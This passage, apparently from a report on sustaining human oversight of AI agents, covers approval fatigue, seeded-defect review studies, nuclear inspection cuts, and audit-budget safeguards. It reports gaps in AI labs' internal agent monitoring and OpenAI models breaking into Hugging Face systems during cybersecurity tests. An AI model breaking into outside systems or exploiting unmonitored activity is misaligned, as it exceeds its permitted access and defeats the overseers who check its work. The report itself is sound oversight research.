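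Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are mostly problems that a user can see. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Both changes should happen when an agent improves, but Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so a hidden fault could have counted as a success.

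Whether auto-approval is a better way to supervise or an erosion of review depends on whether users still catch the problems that matter. The study doesn't show which it is, because it measured what users did and not what they missed.

### Hidden defects and visible failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in code to measure what people miss. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a hidden defect but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

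Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise it. A log that recorded only whether someone had reviewed the code would have shown nearly all of these tasks as reviewed.

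Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is a reason to doubt that experienced Claude Code users have become better at catching hidden problems, although results from 36 people doing short exercises are weak evidence about professionals working on their own code.

Visible failures may have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure. But if a single success can restore people's trust, thousands of uneventful sessions should easily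 do the same.

Learning about their own misses may have helped participants more. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how well their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half, though practice could explain some of the increase. Their confidence hardly changed, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor substitute for testing them with seeded cases.

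### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate could be reasonable, since most prompts concern harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

To find out whether people would notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

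Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with real projects. Approving a prompt takes only seconds, so we can't infer an auditor's hit rate from these results. They do suggest that scrutiny can weaken within a single session, long before a year has passed without incidents.

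In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that both Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of having people approve every action, because users get used to the prompts and start to approve without looking. The report recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is. Developers can then relax the approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

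This is sensible if the demonstration doesn't rely on the approvals. Reviewers who refuse only one in twenty dangerous commands will record very few problems whatever the agent does, and the agent will appear to have earned more autonomy. The companion report also suggests that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears" as users gain experience, but its evidence is Anthropic's autonomy study. A record that includes seeded cases would be a better basis for relaxing approvals.

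### How long drug companies remember a serious error

Whole organisations can also lose interest in safety. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) found that attention to safety at 146 drug companies rose after serious errors and then faded.

Some fading is appropriate, because a company may pay more attention to safety just after an error than it needs to in the long run. But when attention fades on its own, nobody has decided how far it should fall, whereas a switching rule sets that level in advance.

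An audit floor is easiest to get approved in the months after an incident, but a number chosen in alarm may be higher than the organisation will pay for two years later. A floor based on a tolerable delay, such as 55 ordinary random audits a week in the example deployment, can still be justified after people have forgotten the incident.

### Challenger and the moving standard

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The 24 earlier shuttle flights had all returned safely, although engineers had found damaged seals after several of them.

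Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, consider how a run of successes affects the chance that the next attempt will succeed. That chance could rise because people learn, fall because they grow confident and begin to economise, or stay the same. Starbuck and Milliken argue that success encourages organisations to trim safety margins a little at a time. Each cut that does no visible harm seems to show that the margin was unnecessary, so the trimming continues until something fails.

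In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers kept examining the space shuttle's booster joints after flights, analysing the damage and reporting it. But each time they found damage and could explain why it had not caused a disaster, they accepted somewhat more damage as normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

The two accounts suggest different precautions. A fixed minimum number of audits helps if the danger is trimming, but not if reviewers' standards shift, because reviewers could carry out every planned audit and still classify as minor what they would have called serious a year earlier. Regrading old cases, as described earlier, would reveal that shift.

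The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found evidence of both kinds of weakness. NASA had cut its safety and quality staff, which seriously limited the work they could do. NASA and its contractor had also misread the flight record. When they discussed the night before the launch whether cold would affect the seals, they compared only the flights with seal damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. Including the undamaged flights would have made the link between cold and damage much clearer. Seals had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. Challenger took off when the air was just above freezing, so most of the 24 earlier safe flights were poor evidence that this one would be safe.

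### Davis-Besse and the good performer

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure coolant. The lining did not burst, and nobody was hurt.

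GAO concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should have identified or prevented the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The NRC considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it did fewer inspections and asked fewer questions about the plant's condition. The NRC also knew that plants like Davis-Besse could develop cracked tubes and corrosion, but it did not direct its inspectors to look for them because it did not see this as an immediate concern.

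More inspections might not have been enough. According to GAO, NRC inspectors already knew of signs of leakage and corrosion at Davis-Besse, but they did not recognise how important the signs were or fully pass on what they knew. The owner's good reputation may have made the signs look like a housekeeping problem.

The NRC agreed with many of GAO's findings but objected that the report did not give a balanced picture of the agency's actions. It also pointed out that it relies heavily on plant owners for complete and accurate information. That second point was fair, since FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant.

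But it also shows the weakness of inspecting less because of a good reputation. The reputation was based partly on what the owner reported, and inspections were the main way to check those reports. With fewer inspections, the NRC had fewer chances to learn that the reputation was undeserved. The same can happen if an organisation cuts audits of a team because it reports few problems with its agents.

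### The 2026 cut in nuclear inspections

On 25 March 2026, the NRC voted to reduce inspections at all US nuclear plants. Its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in baseline inspection hours, which every plant receives, at 38%. That figure includes changes made in 2025 and cuts to security inspections that the commissioners approved a week later. The document cites 25 years of safe operations under the current inspection system, which began in April 2000, a period that includes the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

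The table shows the plan that NRC staff submitted to the commissioners in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

| Inspection area | Hours per site a year, before | Hours per site a year, after |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem handling, event follow-up and performance indicators | 327 | 165 |
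| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The staff mainly argue that plants have improved much more than inspection has shrunk. Over 25 years, the yearly number of accident precursors (events or faults that could lead towards a serious accident) fell by about 60%. Since 2020, plants have had roughly half as many sudden reactor shutdowns a year as in the system's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings above the lowest level of significance has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. Inspection hours had fallen by only about 7% since 2000.

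*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* makes the same case and attributes part of the improvement to safety equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The staff acknowledge that these trends can't show exactly how many hours of inspection are needed.

The fall in shutdowns is better evidence than a quiet record alone. A reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is present, so weaker inspection cannot explain the fall. The staff also gave little weight to the number of lowest-level findings, because it depended on how inspectors applied the rules and had dropped when the pandemic disrupted inspections.

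The record of precursors is more informative than the absence of accidents, because precursors are common enough to count. About 100 reactors running for 25 years make 2,500 reactor-years without a core meltdown. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.12% a year for each reactor, which still allows for one meltdown every eight years or so across the whole fleet.

However, the staff chose which inspections to cut partly by how little those inspections had found. They compared findings per inspection hour, and recommended less inspection of emergency preparedness and operator training because inspections had not identified significant problems there. In the example deployment, the same measure would favour cutting random audits, even if most bad sessions are unflagged.

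The staff also cited survey data and industry performance in recommending fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the type of damage found at Davis-Besse. The cut would be justified if plants have replaced the parts that tended to crack. Inspections that find no corrosion are a weaker reason for it, particularly if inspectors will now have less time to look.

### Safeguards and objections

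The plan keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant and still covers every inspection area to some extent, which works somewhat like an audit floor. The staff had wanted teams to examine how plants find and correct their own problems only when there was a specific concern. According to Obadina and Siwy, two NRC engineers, the commissioners instead required this inspection every three years, with two inspectors rather than four. This adds about 35 hours a year per site to the staff's plan.

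The staff's own list of drawbacks includes the risk that inspectors will miss hidden faults without large teams examining a plant's design in depth. Less inspection could also delay the discovery of early signs that safety is getting worse.

The NRC also raised the threshold for documenting a problem as a finding. Under the new criteria, a problem generally needs to have had some actual effect. A problem that could make equipment less reliable but hasn't yet would usually count as minor. Plants must still correct minor problems, but fewer will appear in public inspection reports, so the number of published findings will probably fall even if the plants stay the same. One formal objection from inside the agency concerned this change. The NRC has not published the text of the objection, but the sign-off sheet lists a non-concurrence from Region III, the office responsible for Davis-Besse.

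The NRC plans two reviews. One, 24 months after the new engineering inspections begin, will cover only those inspections. It replaces a review of the old inspections, due after January 2027, that the staff considered unnecessary once the inspections were changing. The NRC will therefore have no completed review of the old inspections to compare with the new ones. The other review will cover the whole programme, and the staff aim to finish it by December 2028.

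Even then, it may be too early to detect a change. If there are normally ten precursors a year, chance alone could produce anything from 12 to 29 in two years. If the true rate rose by half, the two-year total would exceed 29 only about half the time. Weaver notes that the NRC could adjust its inspections again after "a significant decline in safety performance". Unlike the industrial switching rules, this condition has no set threshold.

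A 2024 law also required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and a 2025 executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. Plant owners had asked for less oversight. These pressures don't disprove the evidence of improvement, but the staff were looking for reductions, and hours fell in all five areas.

### Who runs the security drills

In a separate decision in April 2026, the NRC changed who leads the mock attacks that test whether guards can defend a plant. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant owners will take over leading these drills by 2028, while the NRC observes.

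The NRC argues that inspectors should judge a plant's overall security instead of checking a list of separate requirements. Its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) estimates the resources needed at about half the previous level. Plant owners will have a larger role in developing the scenarios, but the NRC will still review and approve them.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, calls the new drills a "stage-managed event" run by the people being tested. In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest and goes against what Congress intended when it required the drills after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His criticism is of the drills, not the 38% cut.

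Lyman's objection is strong because attacks on nuclear plants are so rare that years without one provide almost no evidence of how well the guards would respond. The drills do the same job as seeded cases, and a good result is less informative if the people being tested help design the test and then run it. How much less will depend on how strictly the NRC reviews the scenarios and whether the guards can learn the details in advance.

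### Telling a justified cut from erosion

These cases differ most clearly in where the evidence of safety came from. Nuclear plants had fewer sudden shutdowns, which can be counted without an inspection. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC relied on a reputation that inspections were supposed to test. In the example deployment, the closest equivalent to a shutdown count would be the number of problems that surface without an audit, such as customer complaints or payments the bank has to reverse. A drop in these problems per 1,000 sessions would be a better reason to cut audits than a year of audits without findings, provided people remained just as likely to report them.

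The reason the record improved also matters. New safety equipment at a nuclear plant still works when inspectors visit less often, but maintenance might become less careful if staff were careful partly because they expected visits. Similarly, an organisation that has removed an agent's permission to delete records has a lasting reason to audit deletions less, but one that has only seen fewer harmful deletions doesn't know whether the improvement will last.

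A justified cut also leaves enough audits for the organisation to discover if the cut was a mistake. Cutting the example deployment's 80 weekly random audits by 38% would leave about 50, far below the full floor of 75. The average wait to find a fault affecting 20 sessions a week would grow from 18 weeks to 29. The organisation might accept that delay, but it should decide that before making the cut.

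The NRC at least made its decision explicitly, with a date, published reasons, a list of possible drawbacks and a planned assessment, so people can later check whether the reasoning was right. Erosion usually leaves no such record. A user may switch to auto-approval, or an engineer may accept slightly more damage than last time, without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

A written decision can still be a bad one, for example if an organisation carefully documents a cut but bases it entirely on audits that found nothing.

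### What cases chosen after a disaster cannot show

People studied Challenger and Davis-Besse because something went badly wrong. Few people investigate the many organisations that reduce inspections after quiet years and have no serious trouble. These cases can therefore show how slackening might lead to harm, but not how often it does.

Suppose 1,000 organisations have had a quiet decade. Of these, 900 have relaxed their inspections and 100 have not, and each has a 1% chance of a disaster in the following year. On average there will be ten disasters, nine of them at organisations that had relaxed their inspections. Someone who read all ten investigations might conclude that relaxing inspections is dangerous, although in this example it has no effect on the risk.

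Now suppose that relaxing inspections doubles the chance of a disaster to 2%. There would be about 19 disasters, 18 of them at organisations that had relaxed. Those organisations' share of disasters would rise only from 90% to 95%, so the investigations would look much the same whether relaxing was harmless or doubled the risk. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare all the organisations that relaxed with all those that didn't, including the ones without a disaster.

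Hindsight may also make the inspectors' mistake look more obvious than it would have to a competent person at the time. An investigator who knows about the hole in the reactor lid can pick out the signs of corrosion, but the inspectors saw those signs among many others that turned out not to matter.

The drug-company study and the experiments with coding agents avoid part of this problem, because the researchers did not select people or companies for having suffered a disaster. Both are therefore better evidence that attention fades, but neither shows how much more harm a given cut in inspections causes. The experiments also lasted hours instead of years.

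The NRC's cut won't give a clear answer either, because it applies to every plant. Had the NRC started with half the plants, chosen at random, it could have compared them with the rest. An organisation with many teams running agents could test an audit cut this way. It would have to judge the result by problems that surface without audits and by the share of seeded cases that reviewers catch, not by the number of findings. Serious incidents would probably be too rare to compare, but more frequent problems, such as payments that the bank has to reverse, could show within months whether the teams with fewer audits had become less careful.

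## Protecting the budget inside the organisation

An audit budget can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Reviewers may skip audits in a busy week or spend less time on each one, or the organisation may not replace a reviewer who leaves, while the spending plan still shows 100 reviewer-hours a week. To protect the budget, an organisation needs measures that detect this decline before an incident exposes it, and rules that make it harder to audit less than planned.

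### Signs of erosion

Six measures can give early warning, but each can also look healthy while review gets worse.

| Measure | Warning sign | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Planned audits completed | The share falls | A smaller plan, or gaps in the most important audits |
| Minutes per audit | The typical time falls | Skimming by some reviewers behind a steady average |
| Age of the backlog | The oldest unread session gets older | Audits that someone closed without reading |
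| Hit rate on seeded cases | Reviewers find fewer | Kinds of problem that no seeded case covers |
| Share of flags dismissed | The share rises towards 100% | Flags that software discards before a person sees them |
| Reviewer turnover | Experienced reviewers leave | Reviewers who stay but pay less attention |

Suppose the example organisation completes 190 of its 200 weekly audits, or 95%. If all ten missed audits are of irreversible sessions, audits of those sessions fall from 25 a week to 15. The average time to find a fault that spoils four irreversible sessions a week then grows from about 6 weeks to 9.5. Reporting completion separately for flagged, ordinary and irreversible sessions would reveal the shortfall.

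If reviewers postpone the ten audits instead of dropping them, they will have a backlog of a full week's work after 19 weeks. If they take the oldest sessions first, they will then reach each one about a week late, when the bank may no longer be able to reverse a mistaken payment. If they take the newest first, they will do most audits promptly but leave some sessions unread for months. The age of the oldest unread session shows the problem in both cases, as long as sessions closed without being read count as missed audits.

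If the time per audit falls from 30 minutes to 20, the cause could be better software or skimming, and the hit rate on seeded cases helps to show which. Averages can also mislead, because the average is still 30 minutes if half the audits take 5 minutes and the other half take 55.

The share of flags that reviewers dismiss is most useful when they normally confirm some. If one flagged session in 50 is bad, reviewers with a 70% hit rate confirm about 1.7 problems a week, and they would go two weeks without confirming any only 3% of the time by chance. In a quiet period reviewers dismiss every flag anyway, so the measure can't show whether they are still reading carefully. It also leaves out flags that filters discard before reviewers see them. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic sometimes updates the filters in its monitoring system without checking whether they discard more harmful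 cases.

Turnover matters a great deal in a small team. The example organisation has two and a half full-time reviewers, so losing one removes 40% of its reviewer-hours until a replacement is ready. The number of weeks a post is unfilled is therefore more informative than a yearly turnover rate. Some rotation is healthy, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automated systems weakens the skills people need to oversee them, and recommends rotating reviewers to protect their attention.

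Monitoring can cover a high percentage of activity overall and still miss the part that matters most. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

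### The nuclear regulator's scorecard

The NRC keeps similar measures of its own inspection programme. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports 17 of them, of which 12 were green, two yellow and three red. The red ratings were for completing baseline inspections, issuing inspection reports, and the objectivity that resident inspectors gain from varied experience. The yellow ratings were for inspectors' qualifications and for staffing at the plants, where seven resident offices fell below 90% of their full staff.

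Aird explains that a government shutdown in the last quarter of 2025 affected all three red measures and the qualifications measure. He does not see a negative trend and expects these ratings to return to green in 2026. His view is plausible, and plant staffing, which he does not link to the shutdown, was better than in previous years. Still, a missed inspection leaves the same gap in the NRC's knowledge, whatever the reason.

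Later green ratings for completion will be hard to compare with earlier ones, because the NRC has since voted to cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. Inspectors will be able to complete the whole programme while inspecting much less. Similarly, the example organisation could cut its plan from 80 random audits a week to 50, do all 50 and report 100% completion. To avoid this, it should keep comparing completed audits with the old plan for at least a year after a cut.

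For 2024 and 2025, the NRC also suspended its staff's annual self-assessment report to the commissioners because a 2024 law required similar work. The commissioners told staff to keep making the results public where possible. Aird's summary went to a division director on 15 April 2026, three weeks after the commissioners voted for the cut. The commissioners may have seen the ratings in another form, but anyone deciding whether to reduce inspections should first check whether inspectors completed the existing ones.

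### How long a safety survey stays useful

Organisations can also survey staff about how seriously their workplace takes safety. Researchers call staff's shared impression of this the safety climate. In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues tested how long such a survey predicts incidents. They used 7,467 responses from 42 sites of a chemical manufacturer in 12 countries, and more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before the survey and the two years after.

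For each site, the researchers calculated incidents per employee over the first month after the safety climate survey, then over the first two months, the first three, and so on. The survey predicted incidents at several levels of severity, but it stopped predicting the more severe ones after three months. If they had used yearly totals, which are more common, safety climate would have seemed unable to predict severe incidents at all.

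The three-month figure is a rough guide, because it comes from a single survey at one company, and chemical plants differ from teams that run AI agents. It does suggest that a yearly survey is too infrequent and that yearly totals can hide important changes. A quarter is also about the shortest useful period for measuring the hit rate, since four seeded cases a week come to 52 in 13 weeks. The example organisation could therefore review all its measures quarterly. It would have to survey the people who run the agents as well as the reviewers, because two or three reviewers are too few to survey alone.

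### Writing the floor down

Measures help only if someone has to act on them. The organisation can use several commitment devices, rules that limit its own later choices. The evidence for these is mostly indirect and comes mainly from other industries.

The simplest way to protect the budget is to set a minimum number of audits in writing. The example organisation's minimum of 75 random audits takes 37.5 reviewer-hours a week, slightly less than one full-time job. The document should state the number and the reasons for it, including the assumed hit rate and the accepted delay in finding a problem. Anyone who wants to lower the minimum then has to argue for a longer delay, which is harder than arguing that the audits have found nothing.

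The NRC kept its minimum of two resident inspectors per nuclear plant despite a cut, which is some evidence that a stated minimum can survive one. The IRS, by contrast, was able to postpone its random tax audits indefinitely. Two cases are weak evidence, however, and the NRC's minimum applies to the number of inspectors, not to how much they inspect.

An organisation can also rewrite its own commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing risks from its models. Nathan Calvin objects that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company cannot provide enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. People cannot rely much on a commitment that the organisation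 can drop as soon as it becomes expensive, though some flexibility is reasonable because an organisation may learn that an old rule was badly designed.

As a possible compromise, the organisation could require three months' notice before lowering the floor, with the new number and the longer delay that comes with it stated in the announcement. Reviewers and managers would then have time to object, and the organisation could not respond to a tight quarterly budget by lowering the floor in the same quarter.

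The floor becomes a formality if reviewers meet it by rushing. To prevent this, the organisation can define the floor as the number of audits multiplied by the hit rate, the share of seeded cases that reviewers catch. A floor of 52.5 requires 75 audits at a hit rate of 70% but 105 at 50%, so if the rate falls, training the reviewers may be cheaper than doing more audits. The organisation should measure the hit rate over many seeded cases, or chance alone will move the required number of audits up and down.

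### Tying the budget to the volume of work

A fixed floor gives less protection as agents do more work. US meat production strictly ties inspection to output. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. A slaughterhouse therefore cannot expand its hours without more inspection.

The example organisation's 100 reviewer-hours for 20,000 sessions average 18 seconds per session. It could charge teams for that time whenever they run an agent, much as it charges for computing. The audit budget would then grow with agent use, without a new request each year.

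Auditing a fixed share of sessions may be more than the organisation needs after rapid growth, though. Let n be the number of random audits a week, N the number of sessions, s the hit rate and c the reviewer-hours per audit. Suppose k new faults appear per week on average, each fault continues until a random audit reveals it, and one bad session does as much harm as losing h reviewer-hours. A fault then causes N/(n × s) bad sessions on average before the first finding, so

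weekly cost = c × n + k × h × N / (n × s)

The cost is lowest when

n = √(k × h × N / (c × s))

The best number of audits therefore grows with the square root of the number of sessions. The table is based on one new fault a year and harm equal to six reviewer-hours per bad session. With these assumptions, the best number at the present volume is about 81, close to the actual 80. The number of bad sessions before the first finding is in brackets.

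| Sessions a week | Fixed number of audits | Fixed share of sessions | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80 (357) | 80 (357) | 81 (352) |
| 40,000 | 80 (714) | 160 (357) | 115 (498) |
| 200,000 | 80 (3,571) | 800 (357) | 257 (1,112) |

The square-root rule assumes that faults don't arise more often as the number of sessions grows. If growth comes from new tools and new kinds of work, k will rise too, and a fixed share may be about right. A fixed share is also easier to explain and needs no estimate of harm. The organisation could use it for ordinary growth and recalculate if the volume rises tenfold.

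If the charge is per session, teams could reduce it by combining many short sessions into a few long ones. Reviewers would then have to read more in each audit, or would skim. Basing the charge on the number of actions or on computing costs would avoid this. If agent use falls, the organisation should still keep to the fixed minimum for audits.

### Cuts that need a second approver and expire

The manager who benefits from a saving should not be the only person who approves it. The second approver could be the head of risk, or whoever would have to answer for an incident. Similarly, in industrial inspection, suppliers need a responsible authority's approval before they move to reduced inspection.

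If a cut to audits has an end date, the earlier number of audits resumes unless managers renew the cut. The NRC faced the opposite default during the 2025 shutdown, when its funding lapsed and inspections fell behind because Congress had not agreed on a new budget. Suppose two managers at the example organisation approve a cut from 80 random audits a week to the floor of 75, starting on 1 January and lasting 26 weeks. Unless both approve it again, the organisation returns to 80 audits a week in July.

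That cut saves only 65 reviewer-hours over the half-year. The approval process could use up much of that saving, so the process is better suited to larger cuts, including cuts to audits of flagged sessions. The process also works only if the organisation can restore the audits. If it has dismissed a reviewer in the meantime, nobody will be available to do the extra work when the end date arrives. During the trial, reviewers could spend the freed hours on training or making seeded cases, so that they can return to auditing later.

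The second approver of a temporary cut in auditing can start to approve renewals as automatically as users approve coding agents' commands. A manager who receives the same renewal form every six months, always with a clean record attached, will probably sign it. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence, such as a recent hit rate and the number of problems that customers or other teams reported. After two renewals, the organisation could require a full review to decide whether to make the cut permanent.

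### Automatic increases after changes

Switching rules depend on the audit team hearing about updates. Charnock and colleagues discuss the same problem for outside evaluators. Possible triggers for a new assessment include a more capable model, new tools, changes to monitoring or permissions, a serious incident, and signs that a safety control has failed. Many of these are visible only inside the company, and the company and the evaluators may disagree about whether a change is large enough to trigger one.

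An audit team has the same problem on a smaller scale, since product teams can avoid extra audits by describing an update as minor. The organisation can reduce this risk by having the software that installs updates apply the rule, so that a new model version automatically raises the number of sessions drawn for audit. Staff could still ask for an exception, but they would have to record a reason.

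The reviewer time needed depends heavily on the number of major updates. Doubling random audits for 13 weeks takes 520 extra reviewer-hours. With four major updates a year, each increase would begin as the previous one ended, and the organisation would do 160 random audits a week all year. If it does not have the hours for that, it should use smaller increases for smaller changes or limit the increase to the sessions the change affects. Otherwise staff will classify every update as minor to stay within budget.

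### Reports to the board

A board of directors can protect the budget from managers who have to meet a quarterly target. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a senior employee be accountable for responding to outside evaluators' findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. An internal audit team could report its findings in the same way. A short quarterly report takes little time to prepare once the organisation collects the measures above.

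A report that shows only green ratings is of little use to the board. The report should also give the upper bound on bad sessions, the average time to find a given fault, the measured hit rate with its interval, and every cut in force with its end date. The board would then see "no findings" next to the number of bad sessions that could still be occurring.

The report should also name the people who approved each cut. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh warn that people formally responsible for overseeing agents can be blamed for failures they had no real power to prevent. They recommend assigning oversight duties only with the time, training, authority and expertise to carry them out. In the example organisation, a reviewer who misses a problem after management has doubled the workload should not be the only person who has to explain the failure to the board.

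Boards can also lose interest during quiet periods. After eight reassuring reports, directors may spend only two minutes on the ninth. Having the head of the audit team present the report in person, without the managers who set the budget in the room, would at least let directors ask what the team no longer has time to do.

### Embedded evaluators and unannounced visits

Outside evaluators may be better placed than employees to object to a cut. In a September 2026 proposal for embedded assessments, where evaluators work inside an AI company, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access for the evaluators and public reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluators would state whether the removed material was important to their conclusions.

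Evaluators could make unannounced visits where continuous access is not yet possible. The company would know that a visit could happen within an agreed period, but not on which day. Evaluators could then see, before anyone had time to prepare, how many audits were overdue and how reviewers worked. The visits can be expensive, since evaluators may need vetting and company devices, and staff may have to pause other work. They also add less when the evidence is hard to alter. For example, if the audit software records when each audit began and ended, a planned visit may be enough to check the figures.

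The early assessments found weaknesses. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found that some activity went unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account mentions no test of what happens after a monitor flags something, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage. An outside check of the monitors alone would not reveal that reviewers had fallen behind.

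METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI from 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), they found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system at the time, so the findings do not show how much the system covers now. A summer assessment is therefore weak support for an audit budget the following spring.

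These checks can be expensive. In a separate investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI and needed six. They reviewed about 1,300 session records and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI-assisted analysis alone cost roughly $400,000. A smaller organisation could instead ask an outside reviewer to repeat a few dozen of its audits each quarter and compare the results.

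### What METR concluded about Anthropic

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims or tendencies, is low. METR also reviewed part of this report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on the company's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

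For an audit budget, the reason a risk estimate is low matters as much as the estimate. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do much harm, a more capable model could raise it within months. A low estimate of this kind therefore supports keeping human review while monitoring improves, and does not by itself support cutting it.

This was a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has since widened METR's access, announcing on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026, a Japanese news article).

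The company can still keep much of the evidence private. METR's evaluators could publish their main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason would hardly apply to the number of audits completed or the reviewers' hit rate, so evaluators could reasonably ask to publish those.

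*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too closely connected to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is the strongest, because METR cannot order Anthropic to hire reviewers or stop using an agent. But the October review shows that METR is willing to publish conclusions that a company would not welcome, which can make a budget cut harder to hide but cannot prevent it.

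### Whether any rule fixes an amount of human review

None of the main duties on AI companies specifies how many sessions people must audit or for how many hours. The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing this. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues list what overseers must be able to do, including notice anomalies, resist trusting the system too much, and override it. They add that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do this at each decision.

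The Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support. One rule normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it covers only certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It sets the number of people per decision, so it does not help a bank decide how many payment sessions to audit.

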